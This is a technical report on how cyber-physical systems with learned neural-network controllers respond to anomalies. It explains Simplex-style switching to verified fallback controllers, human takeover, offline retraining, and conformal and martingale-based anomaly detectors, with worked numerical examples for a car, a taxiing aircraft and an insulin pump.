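# Responding to anomalies in learned controllers: verified fallback controllers, human takeover and offline retraining

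## Learned controllers, anomalies and the three responses

In a cyber-physical system, software controls a physical process through sensors and actuators. Examples include cars with driver assistance, drones, factory robots and insulin pumps. The controller is the part of the software that chooses the commands. For most of the field's history, engineers derived controllers from equations that describe the process. They now also train controllers, usually neural networks, on recorded data or in simulation. These learned controllers can handle tasks for which nobody could write good rules, but they come without a proof of safety and can fail in situations unlike their training data.

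There are three possible responses when a monitor reports an anomaly. The system can switch within milliseconds to a simpler controller that engineers have proved safe. It can hand control to a person, which takes seconds to minutes. After the event, engineers can retrain the learned controller on the recorded data and release it again, which takes days to months. Each response requires preparation long before anything goes wrong.

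### The control loop

Control engineers call the physical process the plant. Sensors measure it, and software condenses the measurements into the state: the few numbers, such as position, speed and heading, that describe the plant at one moment. The controller turns the state into a command. Actuators (a motor, a brake, a pump) carry the command out, the plant moves to a new state, and the cycle starts again. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, write one turn of this loop as

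x⁺ = F(x, u)

where x is the present state, u the command, F the physics of the plant and x⁺ the state one step later. Because the controller computes u from x, any error it makes now becomes part of the situation it starts from next time. A slightly wrong steering angle in one step is a slightly wrong position in the next. A good controller shrinks such errors from step to step, and a bad one lets them grow.

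Take as an example a car that travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h), can brake at 5 m/s² and updates its commands every 0.1 s. The car is invented and its numbers are illustrative. Its state includes its speed, its position in the lane and the distance to whatever is ahead; its commands are a steering angle and a braking or driving force. With speed v and braking a, the distance it needs to stop is

v² / 2a = 15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5 m.

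Stopping takes 3 seconds, or thirty turns of the loop. Between one command and the next the car covers 1.5 m.

### What changes when the controller is a neural network

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built both kinds of controller for the same laboratory pendulum, which makes the difference easy to see. The task is to keep a pole upright at the end of an arm that a motor swings around. Their conventional controller multiplies the four state variables (two angles and two angular velocities) by four fixed numbers. The team calculated those numbers from the pendulum's equations, which also show how the pole will behave near the upright position.

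The learned controller for that pendulum has 769 parameters, none of which means anything alone. An evolutionary algorithm found their values in simulation, over 250 generations of 50 candidate networks each, by keeping the candidates that held the pole up longest with the least motor effort. The resulting network did well in the simulated episodes, but this procedure doesn't establish how it behaves in states that those episodes never reached.

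In larger systems, the trained component often estimates the system's state from sensor data. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, studied a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centreline of a runway. A neural network estimates from each image the aircraft's distance from the line (p) and its heading error (θ), and the formula u = tan(−0.74p − 0.44θ) converts these estimates into a steering command. The formula is easy to analyse, but the network is not, and its errors directly affect the steering. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, use "controller" for the whole path from perception through planning to low-level commands, and this report uses "learned controller" in the same broad sense.

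Such a controller can go wrong in several ways. Operating conditions may drift away from the training data. An attacker may flip the output by altering the input too slightly for a person to notice. The output may also arrive late, because the hardware and software that run neural networks are designed for good average speed and do not limit the worst-case delay. In the pendulum experiment, the round trip through the network took from 0.3 to just under 4 milliseconds, in a loop that needs a new command every 4 milliseconds.

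### Why proof in advance is usually out of reach

Engineers can try to prove, before the system runs, that the network keeps the plant safe from every starting state in a given region. A verification tool computes the set of states the plant could occupy at each step up to a chosen horizon, and checks that none of these sets contains a forbidden state. Each step takes a lot of computation because of the network. In the most common design every neuron is either on or off, so n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ patterns, and the possibilities multiply with each control step. Tools therefore compute a somewhat larger set that is easier to describe. The excess builds up over the steps, and if the enlarged set includes a forbidden state, the result is inconclusive because the plant itself may be unable to reach that state.

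Theoretical results leave little hope for a general verification method. Detailleur, Onder and Wahby (2025) point out in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* that deciding whether a loop settles down is in general NP-hard even when its network has a single neuron, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) studied small networks, with layers only four neurons wide, that run repeatedly on their own output. Deciding whether such a network can reach a given region is NP-complete for short horizons, much harder when the horizon may be exponentially long, and undecidable when the horizon is unbounded, meaning that no algorithm answers correctly in every case.

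These are worst-case results. Bournez and colleagues obtain them with networks that imitate arbitrary computer programs, which a lane-keeping network does not do, so the practical performance of tools is a better guide. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, ran six tools, including a new one of their own, on twelve standard closed-loop problems in discrete time. The safety claim holds in eight of the problems, and the new tool certified six of those. It took half a second to certify an adaptive cruise controller with six state variables over fifty steps, a problem fairly similar to the example car. None of the six tools certified a quadrotor with twelve state variables or a spacecraft docking manoeuvre with only four, and the team still calls scalability the central obstacle. The loop is not the only source of difficulty, since Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025),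 in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe neural network verification in general as an open problem.

Cameras add an obstacle that faster tools would not remove. A theorem about the taxiing aircraft would need a mathematical description of the camera's image at every position and in every light, and Gupta and colleagues note that such a description is generally not available. They instead used a flight simulator to render an image at each point of a grid of about a million states, and repeated this for twelve combinations of runway, time of day and cloud. This test is thorough, but it proves nothing about any other combination. The standards of safety-critical industries are also hard to meet by testing alone. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the threshold in commercial aviation is about one failure in a billion flight hours, which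 is far more than anyone can fly before release.

An exception is possible if designers give up ordinary networks from the start. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) works with trained controllers that have an exact equivalent as a circuit of logic gates. These controllers divide their inputs into finitely many cells, so the tool avoids much of the work of bounding a network over a continuous region. Where a proof fails, engineers can patch the circuit locally. Controllers of this type have matched conventional networks on demanding simulated tasks such as humanoid walking. The approach may spread, but the realistic assumption for the camera-driven systems already on roads and runways is still that the learned controller has no proof.

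### What counts as an anomaly

An anomaly is an input, state or behaviour outside the conditions under which engineers trained or validated the learned controller. People use the word loosely to cover unfamiliar inputs, faulty components and dangerous physical states, but these call for different responses.

An unfamiliar input is a measurement unlike the training data, such as one the example car might take with a low sun on a wet road, and it may do no harm. Gupta and colleagues found that an aircraft often left the runway after daytime images from near the runway's edge, but not after similar images at night, because the runway lights helped the network estimate the position. They therefore count an image as anomalous only if the aircraft would go on to leave the runway under its learned controller. This test excludes strange images that do not disturb the steering and can include ordinary-looking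 ones. A monitor that reacts to every strange input will interrupt a system that was working well, and a monitor that checks one module at a time can miss small errors that add up to a crash.

A faulty component is a part of the loop that no longer works as it should, such as a blind sensor, a weak actuator or a stalled computer. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (2019), an experiment with simulated flight, represents a failing actuator by a factor between 1 (healthy) and 0 (complete failure) that multiplies the effect of every command. If the brakes of the example car dropped to a factor of 0.5, they would deliver 2.5 m/s² and the stopping distance would double to 45 m. The camera images would still look normal, and more training data would not repair the brakes.

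Whether a physical state is dangerous depends only on physics. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, so it violates no rule yet, but no command can prevent the crash. The example car is also in a dangerous state when it is 20 m from a stationary obstacle that it cannot steer around, because it needs 22.5 m to stop. Every sensor may be working and every image may be familiar. A dangerous state need not be an anomaly as defined, since a learned controller can also make mistakes under conditions that its training covered. The opposite of a dangerous state is one in the recoverable region, the set of states from which the safe controller is guaranteed to keep the plant safe.

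How much time is left depends mostly on the physical state. If the controller receives an odd image on an empty road, there is time to ask a person, but not if an obstacle is 25 m away.

### The three responses

The fastest response is to switch controllers. In the Simplex architecture, a learned controller and a safe controller run side by side, and a decision module selects at each step which of them acts on the plant. The learned controller acts while the state stays inside the recoverable region, and the safe controller takes over when the state is about to leave it. On the pendulum, Nesti and colleagues ran this check every 2 milliseconds. The safe controller can be crude. Zheng and colleagues list emergency braking, hovering and driving at restricted speed among the options, and for the example car it could be full braking in a straight line. The scheme requires a safe controller with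 a proof, which holds only under stated assumptions, and a recoverable region that engineers have worked out in advance or that the system can compute fast enough while it runs. The scheme is attractive because the learned controller itself needs no proof.

A person can use judgement in situations that nobody foresaw, which no safe controller can do, but takes far longer to act. The example car travels 15 m every second, so during a two-second delay it covers 30 m, more than it needs to brake to a stop. The person must also be available and understand what is happening. Zheng and colleagues say that operators need to see why the system intervened, which assumption failed and whether the safe controller already has control.

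Hobbs and colleagues recount an incident in which no human was available to take over. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, understood the situation and radioed three times for him to recover, but the student could not hear him and the instructor had no access to the controls. An automatic system that the Air Force had introduced less than two years before detected the coming collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive. It is an example of runtime assurance, the wider family of methods that check or correct an unverified controller's commands while the system runs, with the pilot as the unverified controller.

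Offline retraining reduces the chance that another vehicle gets into the same trouble, but it cannot help the one that is in trouble now. *AutoRepair* (2023) describes one procedure, tried on six industrial control systems: compare the system's recorded behaviour with the safety requirements, find the stretches where it was unsafe, work out better commands for them, add the corrected examples to the training data and train the network again. This requires recordings good enough to reconstruct the event. It also requires a release process, in which someone tests the new version and decides whether it may replace the old one, because retraining may correct one mistake but introduce another. A Simplex architecture reduces this work somewhat because, as Hobbs and colleagues observe, the safety argument for the runtime mechanism does not depend on the learned controller, so engineers need not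 repeat it after every update.

### Insulin delivery, where stopping is not safe

The same scheme can apply to medical devices such as the artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin in a closed loop to people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies have lost the cells that produce it. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm computes a dose and a pump delivers it. *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) describes a system that gives a new dose every five minutes. The algorithm can be a trained network. The review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports a pilot trial in which six adults each spent a week on a system whose network fits into 11 kilobytes and closely reproduces the doses of the conventional algorithm it replaced.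 The trial suggests that the idea is workable, but it was too small and short to provide evidence about rare failures.

Many of these devices rely on the patient to announce meals. If the patient eats without announcing it, the pump delivers no dose for the meal and glucose rises. Ngabonziza and colleagues treat an unannounced meal as a condition the system was not designed for, and they add that a fault in the pump or its controller can cause the same rise. It is therefore impossible to tell from rising glucose alone whether the situation is unfamiliar or a component is faulty.

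The car's obvious safe action is to stop, but the pump has no equivalent. Without insulin, glucose rises to harmful levels, and some patients develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous acidification of the blood. Too much insulin drives glucose dangerously low. A safe controller for a pump therefore has to keep dosing cautiously for as long as the anomaly lasts.

The time scale is different too. In a trial reported in *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* (Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues, 2023), a neural network recognised 83.3% of unannounced meals, taking 25.9 minutes on average. A warning that slow would be useless in the example car, but a patient who is awake can still act on it.

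## What the anomaly detector must provide

All three responses start with an alarm from the anomaly detector. The alarm must come before the plant leaves the recoverable region, and false alarms must be rare enough that operators keep trusting it. Engineers also have to choose whether an unfamiliar input or a dangerous state triggers the alarm, because each needs a different kind of test.

### Two kinds of trigger

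A statistical trigger compares the current input with data from normal operation and raises an alarm when the input differs too much from that data. A physical trigger tests whether the state is close to the edge of the recoverable region. It needs a model of the plant but no examples of normal inputs. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a physical trigger by Musau and colleagues, which computes the states the plant could reach within a short time and passes control to a safety controller if any are unsafe.

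An input can be unfamiliar while the plant is safe. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. For many settings the motion looked very unlike the training data, yet the pole stayed well within the permitted 12 degrees. In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) found the same with a simulated car on a road painted with black lines meant to mislead it. Their statistical detector raised an alarm in all 105 test drives, but the car crashed in only 69.

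A controller can also fail on inputs that are not statistically unusual. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, simulated the taxiing aircraft in the morning, in the evening and at night, under clear and overcast skies. In all these conditions, an aircraft that started too close to the edge left the runway because it had too little room to turn back. A statistical detector whose reference data include images taken near the edge would probably not raise an alarm.

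The physical trigger is not enough on its own because it relies on knowing the state. In another experiment by Cai and Koutsoukos, a network estimated the distance to a stationary car from camera images. Simulated rain, which changed the images but not the grip of the tyres, raised the estimation error to almost 11 m, and the car crashed. A physical test that used the same estimate would have been wrong by the same amount. If the example car is 19 m from an obstacle but the estimate from its camera is 30 m, the test gives a margin of 7.5 m when the car can no longer stop in time.

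Perception is often the weak part of the system. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) reports 54 simulated driving scenarios in which the controllers were always safe when given the true state. With a learned perception module, 45 of the 54 ended in a collision or a lane departure. A runtime correction based on the module's past errors prevented this in 33 of the 45. In the other 12, the errors fell outside the range of the data used to build the correction. A statistical alarm is therefore useful even alongside a good physical test, because it can warn that the state estimate may be wrong.

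### Inductive conformal anomaly detection

Most anomaly detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as an anomaly. Inductive conformal anomaly detection sets this threshold so that the false-alarm rate has a known bound. Cai and Koutsoukos applied it to camera images for the braking system just described, which takes 20 images a second.

Engineers first split their recordings of normal operation into a training set and a smaller calibration set. In the braking experiment, the training set had 8,160 images and the calibration set had n = 2,040. The engineers use the training set to train a model that gives stranger inputs higher scores. Cai and Koutsoukos tried two such models. One is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, and the score is the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image. The other network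 maps normal images close to a fixed point, and the score is the squared distance from that point. The engineers then freeze the model, run it on the calibration set, and store the scores.

While the car drives, the detector scores each new image and converts the score into a p-value:

p = (number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score + 1) / (n + 1)

If ten of the 2,040 calibration images score at least as high as the new one, p = 11/2,041, or about 0.5%. A small p-value means few normal images look this strange. If the detector raises an alarm whenever p ≤ α, a normal input sets it off with probability at most α. Cai and Koutsoukos left out the two +1 terms, but *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) includes them because they make this guarantee exact for a calibration set of any size.

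The formula also limits how strict the threshold can be. With n calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a threshold of 0.1% needs at least 999 inputs. Cai and Koutsoukos had 127 for the painted-line experiment, so the corrected formula would never give a p-value below about 0.8%.

Alarms based on single images are too sensitive. In one normal drive the p-values dropped because the autoencoder could not rebuild a speed-limit sign, and they recovered once the car had passed it. The detector therefore combines p-values into a running product called a martingale:

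M = (ε p₁^(ε−1)) × (ε p₂^(ε−1)) × … × (ε pₙ^(ε−1)), with ε between 0 and 1

Here n is the number of p-values so far. With ε = 0.5, each factor is 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies M by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. While the inputs are normal, the expected factor is 1, and only a run of small p-values makes M large. Cai and Koutsoukos average over all values of ε so they don't have to choose one.

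The alarm goes off when M reaches a threshold λ. By Ville's inequality, the probability that M ever reaches λ while the inputs remain normal is at most 1/λ. With λ = 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1% over a stream of any length. Starting from M = 1, three p-values of 0.01 in a row raise M to 5³ = 125 and set off the alarm.

After a long normal period the alarm is much slower. With ε = 0.5, M typically shrinks by about 18% per step when nothing is wrong. After a minute at ten inputs a second it is so small that about 75 consecutive p-values of 0.01, or 7.5 seconds of them, are needed to reach 100. Practical detectors avoid this by forgetting the past. Hennhöfer and colleagues offer a version that keeps restarting the product and preserves the bound on false alarms. Cai and Koutsoukos used the last 5 to 20 images for one detector. For the other they generated several variations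 of each image, computed M from those, and kept a running sum

S ← max(0, S + M − δ)

where the constant δ pulls the sum back towards zero in normal operation. They chose the thresholds of both detectors by a search that aimed at a short delay, so Ville's bound does not apply to their results.

In 200 simulated drives, both detectors flagged all 92 that went into rain heavier than any in the training data. False alarms occurred in at most two of the 108 normal drives, and with some settings in none. But the normal drives may have been too short to show that false alarms are rare. The one that the paper describes in detail lasted seven seconds, and if that is typical, all 108 add up to about 13 minutes. A detector that averages five false alarms an hour would produce none in that time about a third of the time.

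### What the guarantee covers

The conformal guarantee limits false alarms but not missed anomalies, so a scoring model can satisfy it and detect nothing. In *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos reports a test on airport images in which aircraft and ground vehicles were the familiar classes and the detector had to flag people as new. The area under the ROC curve was about 0.85, well short of what a safety function needs. At that level, a randomly chosen picture of a person gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar picture about 85% of the time.

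The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. But a manufacturer collects one set and installs it in every vehicle, so if that set is unrepresentative, the whole fleet has too many false alarms. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a correction that makes the p-values valid for the particular set in use, with a chosen confidence such as 90%. The correction raises the p-values, so the detector misses more anomalies.

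Exchangeability is the assumption that causes the most trouble. Data are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally probable, including every position of the new input among the calibration inputs. Successive camera images are not exchangeable because each looks much like the one before. Cai and Koutsoukos note that M would keep growing on such a sequence even in normal driving. They argue that images within a short window differ mainly by noise and can therefore be treated as exchangeable. This argument is weak for their longest window of twenty images, which spans about 27 m of road at their car's speed of 27 m/s.

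Researchers have weakened the assumption in several ways. If normal conditions shift, for example to include more night driving, engineers can give more weight to the calibration inputs that resemble the new conditions. Hennhöfer and colleagues stress that this works only where the old and new conditions overlap, so weighting won't help in snow if the calibration set contains no snow. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) uses weighted scores for sensor signals that change over time, in a method that is meant to let operators set the alarm rate directly.

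### Training a detector on system failures

A different approach is to train the detector to recognise the inputs that lead to failure. This was the idea of Gupta and colleagues in 2023, whose definition of an anomaly depends on whether the aircraft would leave the runway. To label images by that definition they had to know the outcome from every starting state. For each state x they computed

V(x) = the smallest distance to the runway's edge during the next 8 seconds under the learned controller

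with the distance counted as negative beyond the edge. If V(x) ≤ 0, the aircraft leaves the runway, and the image from that state gets the label "anomalous". Nobody has to inspect the images. The team drew 20,000 states for each of its twelve simulated settings, which gave 240,000 labelled images, and trained a standard image classifier on them in about an hour. The classifier then judges each new image without knowing the state.

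The classifier was tested at 5 pm, a time not covered in the training data, on three runways from the training data and two new ones. It flagged between 90.3% and 97.4% of the dangerous images, and its overall accuracy was between 89.7% and 98.2%. The lowest figures came from one of the new runways. Most errors were close to the boundary between safe and unsafe states, where almost identical images have opposite labels. Training on past failures also did not prepare the classifier for new kinds of failure. It did poorly on a runway with yellow lines, which confused the steering network and did not appear in the training data.

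Two common alternatives did worse. One labelled an image as anomalous whenever the steering network's position estimate was off by more than a threshold. It flagged some large errors that did no harm and missed some small ones that took the aircraft off the runway, and changing the threshold did not help. The other used five copies of the network, trained from different starting weights, and treated disagreement among them as a sign of trouble. In some states the five copies agreed on a wrong answer, and in others, near the middle of the range, they disagreed although the aircraft was safe.

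Each alarm triggered a simple fallback that reduced the aircraft's speed by 0.01 m/s. In one test case, this fallback cut the share of starting states that led off the runway from 25.75% to 18.24%. The weakness of the fallback may partly explain why the improvement was modest. An aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s needs 500 alarms to stop, which takes 20 seconds at the 25 images a second that the combined system could process.

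Chakraborty and colleagues, the same three researchers, added a guarantee the next year. They calibrate the classifier's threshold only on images that lead to failure, so the conformal argument now limits misses, and a dangerous image sets off the alarm with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee is more useful for a safety function, but it still assumes that future failures resemble those in the calibration set, so it would not have covered the yellow lines.

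Lin and colleagues dropped the images in 2025 and predicted the danger itself. Their monitor takes the last five states of a small simulated racing car, predicts the next five, and computes the smallest predicted distance to a wall minus a required 0.3 m. It raises an alarm if this margin falls below a reserve C, which it adjusts continually to its own recent errors. The reserve is set so that a fraction δₜ of past errors exceeds it, and after each step

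δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

where δ is the target error rate, γ a small step size, and eₜ is 1 if the last error exceeded the reserve and 0 otherwise. Too many errors make δₜ fall and the reserve grow. No assumption about exchangeability is needed, but the guarantee holds only on average over a long run. With the team's values, δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the reserve is sure to suffice in 90% of steps eventually, but in only 79.5% over the first 200.

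Under ordinary conditions, prediction without a safety margin caught 40% of upcoming collisions, and adding a fixed margin from standard conformal prediction raised this to 66%. An adaptive margin, combined with extra predictors trained on the cases that went badly, did better than both in nearly all tests. The monitor was given the exact positions of the car and the obstacles, so these figures don't account for perception errors.

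Other recent methods try to identify what kind of failure is coming. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) groups recorded failures into types and gives the list to a language model that monitors the scene. The list made the model's warnings more accurate, and in indoor navigation they were as accurate as those of a classifier trained for that environment. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) combines a classifier for known failures with an anomaly detector for the rest, because a robot can't be trained in advance to recognise every failure. If the type of failure is known, the system can choose a suitable response; otherwise it can only respond cautiously.

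### The time available

An alarm is useful only if

detection delay + response time < time left before the state becomes unrecoverable.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) states this requirement for robots in general. The response time ends when the new commands reach the plant. It excludes the stopping manoeuvre because the recoverable region already allows for that.

For the example car at distance d from a stationary obstacle, the time left is (d − 22.5)/15 seconds. A physical test and the switch to the safe controller might together take two steps of the loop, or 0.2 s. One of Cai and Koutsoukos's detectors took 0.66 s on average at a setting with no false alarms, and one more step for the switch brings the total to 0.76 s. If a driver takes two seconds to act on the same alarm, the total is 2.66 s.

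| Distance when the anomaly begins | Time left | Physical test, then switch (0.2 s) | Statistical alarm, then switch (0.76 s) | Statistical alarm, then driver (2.66 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 0.5 s | in time | too late | too late |
| 40 m | 1.2 s | in time | in time | too late |
| 70 m | 3.2 s | in time | in time | in time |

The table makes the statistical alarm look better than it is, because 0.66 s is an average and safety depends on the slowest alarm. Computing time also matters. The autoencoder with 20 variations per image took 75 milliseconds to process each image, but a new image arrived every 50 milliseconds, so it could not have kept up. The other model took about 2 milliseconds.

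Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. When Cai and Koutsoukos raised the threshold of one detector from 12 to 14, the single false alarm disappeared, but the average delay grew from 14.4 to 17.8 images, an increase of 0.17 s. The example car travels 2.6 m in that extra time.

Timely detection is necessary but not sufficient to prevent failure. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) analysed 30 simulated drives that had a runtime monitor and failed even though the fallback activated. Detection was late or absent in only nine, so a faster alarm would probably not have helped in most cases.

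### What false alarms cost

At ten decisions a second a detector makes 36,000 decisions an hour. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per decision sounds low, but it gives

36,000 × 0.001 = 36 false alarms an hour,

or one every 100 seconds. Because neighbouring images are similar, the alarms would probably come in bursts. An insulin pump that decides every five minutes needs three and a half days to make 1,000 decisions, so the same rate gives about two false alarms a week.

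If the response is a brief switch to the safe controller, 36 false alarms an hour may be tolerable, since at half a second each they take up 18 seconds. How disruptive they are depends on what the safe controller does in that half second. If it only holds the car to a restricted speed, the passengers may not notice. Full braking would slow the car by 9 km/h each time, with other traffic behind it. In the taxiing experiment, a false alarm reduced speed by only 0.01 m/s, but because the fallback acted so gently, it was also slow when the danger was real.

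A request to the driver every 100 seconds would defeat the purpose of automation, and a driver who has answered thirty false requests may well ignore the next one. Limiting false requests to one an hour would require a false-alarm rate of 1 in 36,000 decisions. With single p-values, that rate requires a calibration set of at least 35,999 inputs, and one false request in 100 hours requires 3.6 million. Combining evidence over time is more practical. If the martingale restarts with each trip and its assumptions hold, a threshold of 100 limits false requests to one trip in a hundred.

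Recording for later training is the least demanding response while the car is on the road. Thirty-six 20-second clips an hour make 12 minutes of data, and recording them disturbs nobody on board. But people have to sort the clips afterward, and if a real anomaly occurs once in ten hours, they have 360 false alarms to sort for every real one.

Recordings have an advantage here because they can be judged in a batch instead of one at a time as they arrive. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts a batch of m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the clips with the k smallest p-values. If the data meet its assumptions, this limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged clips to α. In a demonstration by Hennhöfer and colleagues on a public dataset, with α set to 20%, the procedure flagged 99% of the real anomalies,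 and 18% of the flagged items were false alarms. A car that must respond within a tenth of a second cannot wait for a batch, and versions of the procedure that work one item at a time detect fewer anomalies.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) uses one alarm both to switch the vehicle from learned to rule-based object detection and to start a recording for retraining. This is simple to build, but a single threshold high enough to avoid needless switches misses many of the borderline cases that would be useful for training. The consequences described above favour separate thresholds, with a low one for recording and a much higher one for requests to the driver.

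## How the Simplex architecture switches to a safe controller

The Simplex architecture combines a physical trigger with a safe controller that can take over at the next step of the loop. Its inventors wanted to replace the control software of running factories and defence systems without having to trust the new version. They did not have neural networks in mind, but learned controllers also have to be used without being trusted.

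### Upgrading software in a running plant

Work on Simplex began in the 1990s at the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University funded by the US Department of Defense. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose researchers had improved yield and quality in a pilot plant. The improvement needed only small changes to the control program, but the line manager refused to install them. The technician who wrote the program had left, and the last attempt to modify it had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

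Critical systems usually guarded against computer failures by running the same program on several computers and using the majority's output, but this did not help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade only a minority of the computers, the rest outvote them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new program has a bug, the system fails. Sha and colleagues avoided this "upgrade paradox" by letting the old and new programs give different outputs, as long as both keep the plant within agreed limits. They compare this to the oxygen masks in an airliner, which are a poor substitute for a pressurised cabin but keep the passengers alive.

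In a demonstration of Simplex, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote the controller and inserted any bugs they liked. Their changes could improve control of the pendulum but not degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the method to a machine that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing. *A Technical History of the SEI* (Druffel, 2017), the Software Engineering Institute's own account of its work, lists the F-22 and F-35 fighters among the later applications.

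### Why one simple component is better than several complex ones

Lui Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* made the general argument for tolerating software errors by putting effort into one simple component. The main method at the time was N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the computer takes a majority vote.

*Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides that adapts Sha's own, starts from three observations: complex software has more bugs, the last few bugs are much harder to find than the first, and every budget is finite. A formula that fits them is

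reliability = e^(−kCt/E)

where C is the complexity of the program, E the effort spent on it, t the length of the mission and k a constant. Suppose that one complex program, with the whole budget, gets through 90.5% of its missions without a failure (kCt/E = 0.1). If three teams share the budget, the exponent triples and each version reaches only r = 74.1%. A two-out-of-three vote then succeeds with probability

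3r² − 2r³ = 83.3%

even if the versions fail independently. The single program is better.

However, the comparison depends on how reliable the single program is. If it reaches 99.0%, three independent versions reach 99.7% by voting, and voting breaks even when the single program is at about 96%. Safety-critical software should be well above that, so the case against voting depends on whether the versions really fail independently. Knight and Leveson found in 1986 that they do not. As *reliability via n version programming* (2026) recounts, people who wrote the same program separately sometimes made the same mistake, and later studies confirmed this, although the share of common faults varied. If all three versions share a mistake that causes a failure in 1% of missions, voting cannot raise reliability above 99%. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) also concludes that voting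 improves reliability too little to justify its cost.

The formula also suggests that reducing C is a better use of the budget. In the first example, a component one tenth as complex that gets half the effort would reach 98.0%. This figure is illustrative, because the formula is only an assumed shape that matches the observations. The formula also leaves out the greatest advantage of a simple component, that engineers may be able to prove it correct.

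A simple component cannot do everything the complex one does, but it only has to meet the critical requirement. The slides give power steering as an example: if the power fails, a mechanical linkage still lets the driver steer, though with more effort. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* describes a similar division in the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

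### The recoverable region and the switching condition

The decision module defines safety with a safe set S, which contains every state that violates no safety requirement. If the only requirement for the example car is not to hit a stationary obstacle at distance d, S contains every state with d > 0. Checking only that the next state is in S would not be enough. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) points out that physical systems have inertia. At a steady 15 m/s, the check would not block a command until the car was about 1.5 m from the obstacle, and the car would hit it at 52 km/h despite full braking.

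The decision module therefore uses the recoverable region R, which is smaller than S. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give a formal definition. With F for the physics of the plant, as before, u for the learned controller's command and κ(x) for the safe controller's command in state x, the requirements are:

- R ⊆ S, so R contains no unsafe state.
- If x ∈ R, then F(x, κ(x)) ∈ R. Once in R, the plant stays there for as long as the safe controller acts.
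- If x ∈ R and F(x, u) ∉ R, the decision module switches to the safe controller. This is the switching condition.

Phan and colleagues define R as the largest set with the first two properties. A smaller set with both properties is just as safe but makes the decision module switch earlier. The module must block every command that leads out of R, but it may also block harmless ones.

For the example car, let the safe controller apply full braking at 5 m/s² until the car stands still. R then contains every state in which the distance exceeds the stopping distance:

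d > v² / 10.

Full braking keeps the car in R. In one step of 0.1 s from 15 m/s, the car covers 1.475 m and slows to 14.5 m/s. Its stopping distance falls by the same amount, from 22.5 m to 21.025 m. Both sides of the inequality therefore shrink equally, and the spare distance stays the same until the car stops. Phan and colleagues use the same kind of rule for a small ground rover.

### Why the plant stays safe

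The proof is by induction on the steps of the loop. Suppose the plant is in R at some step. If the decision module passes on the learned controller's command, the next state is in R, because the module blocks every command that leads out of R. If the module switches to the safe controller, the next state is also in R, because that controller keeps the plant there. A plant that starts in R therefore never leaves it, and since R contains no unsafe state, the plant never reaches one.

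The proof puts no condition on u, so it holds even if the learned controller has a bug, has had no training or is under an attacker's control. Mehmood and colleagues use the same induction for a variant in which even the safe controller has not been proved safe. Their decision module stores a sequence of commands that it has already checked and replaces it only with another sequence that passes the same check.

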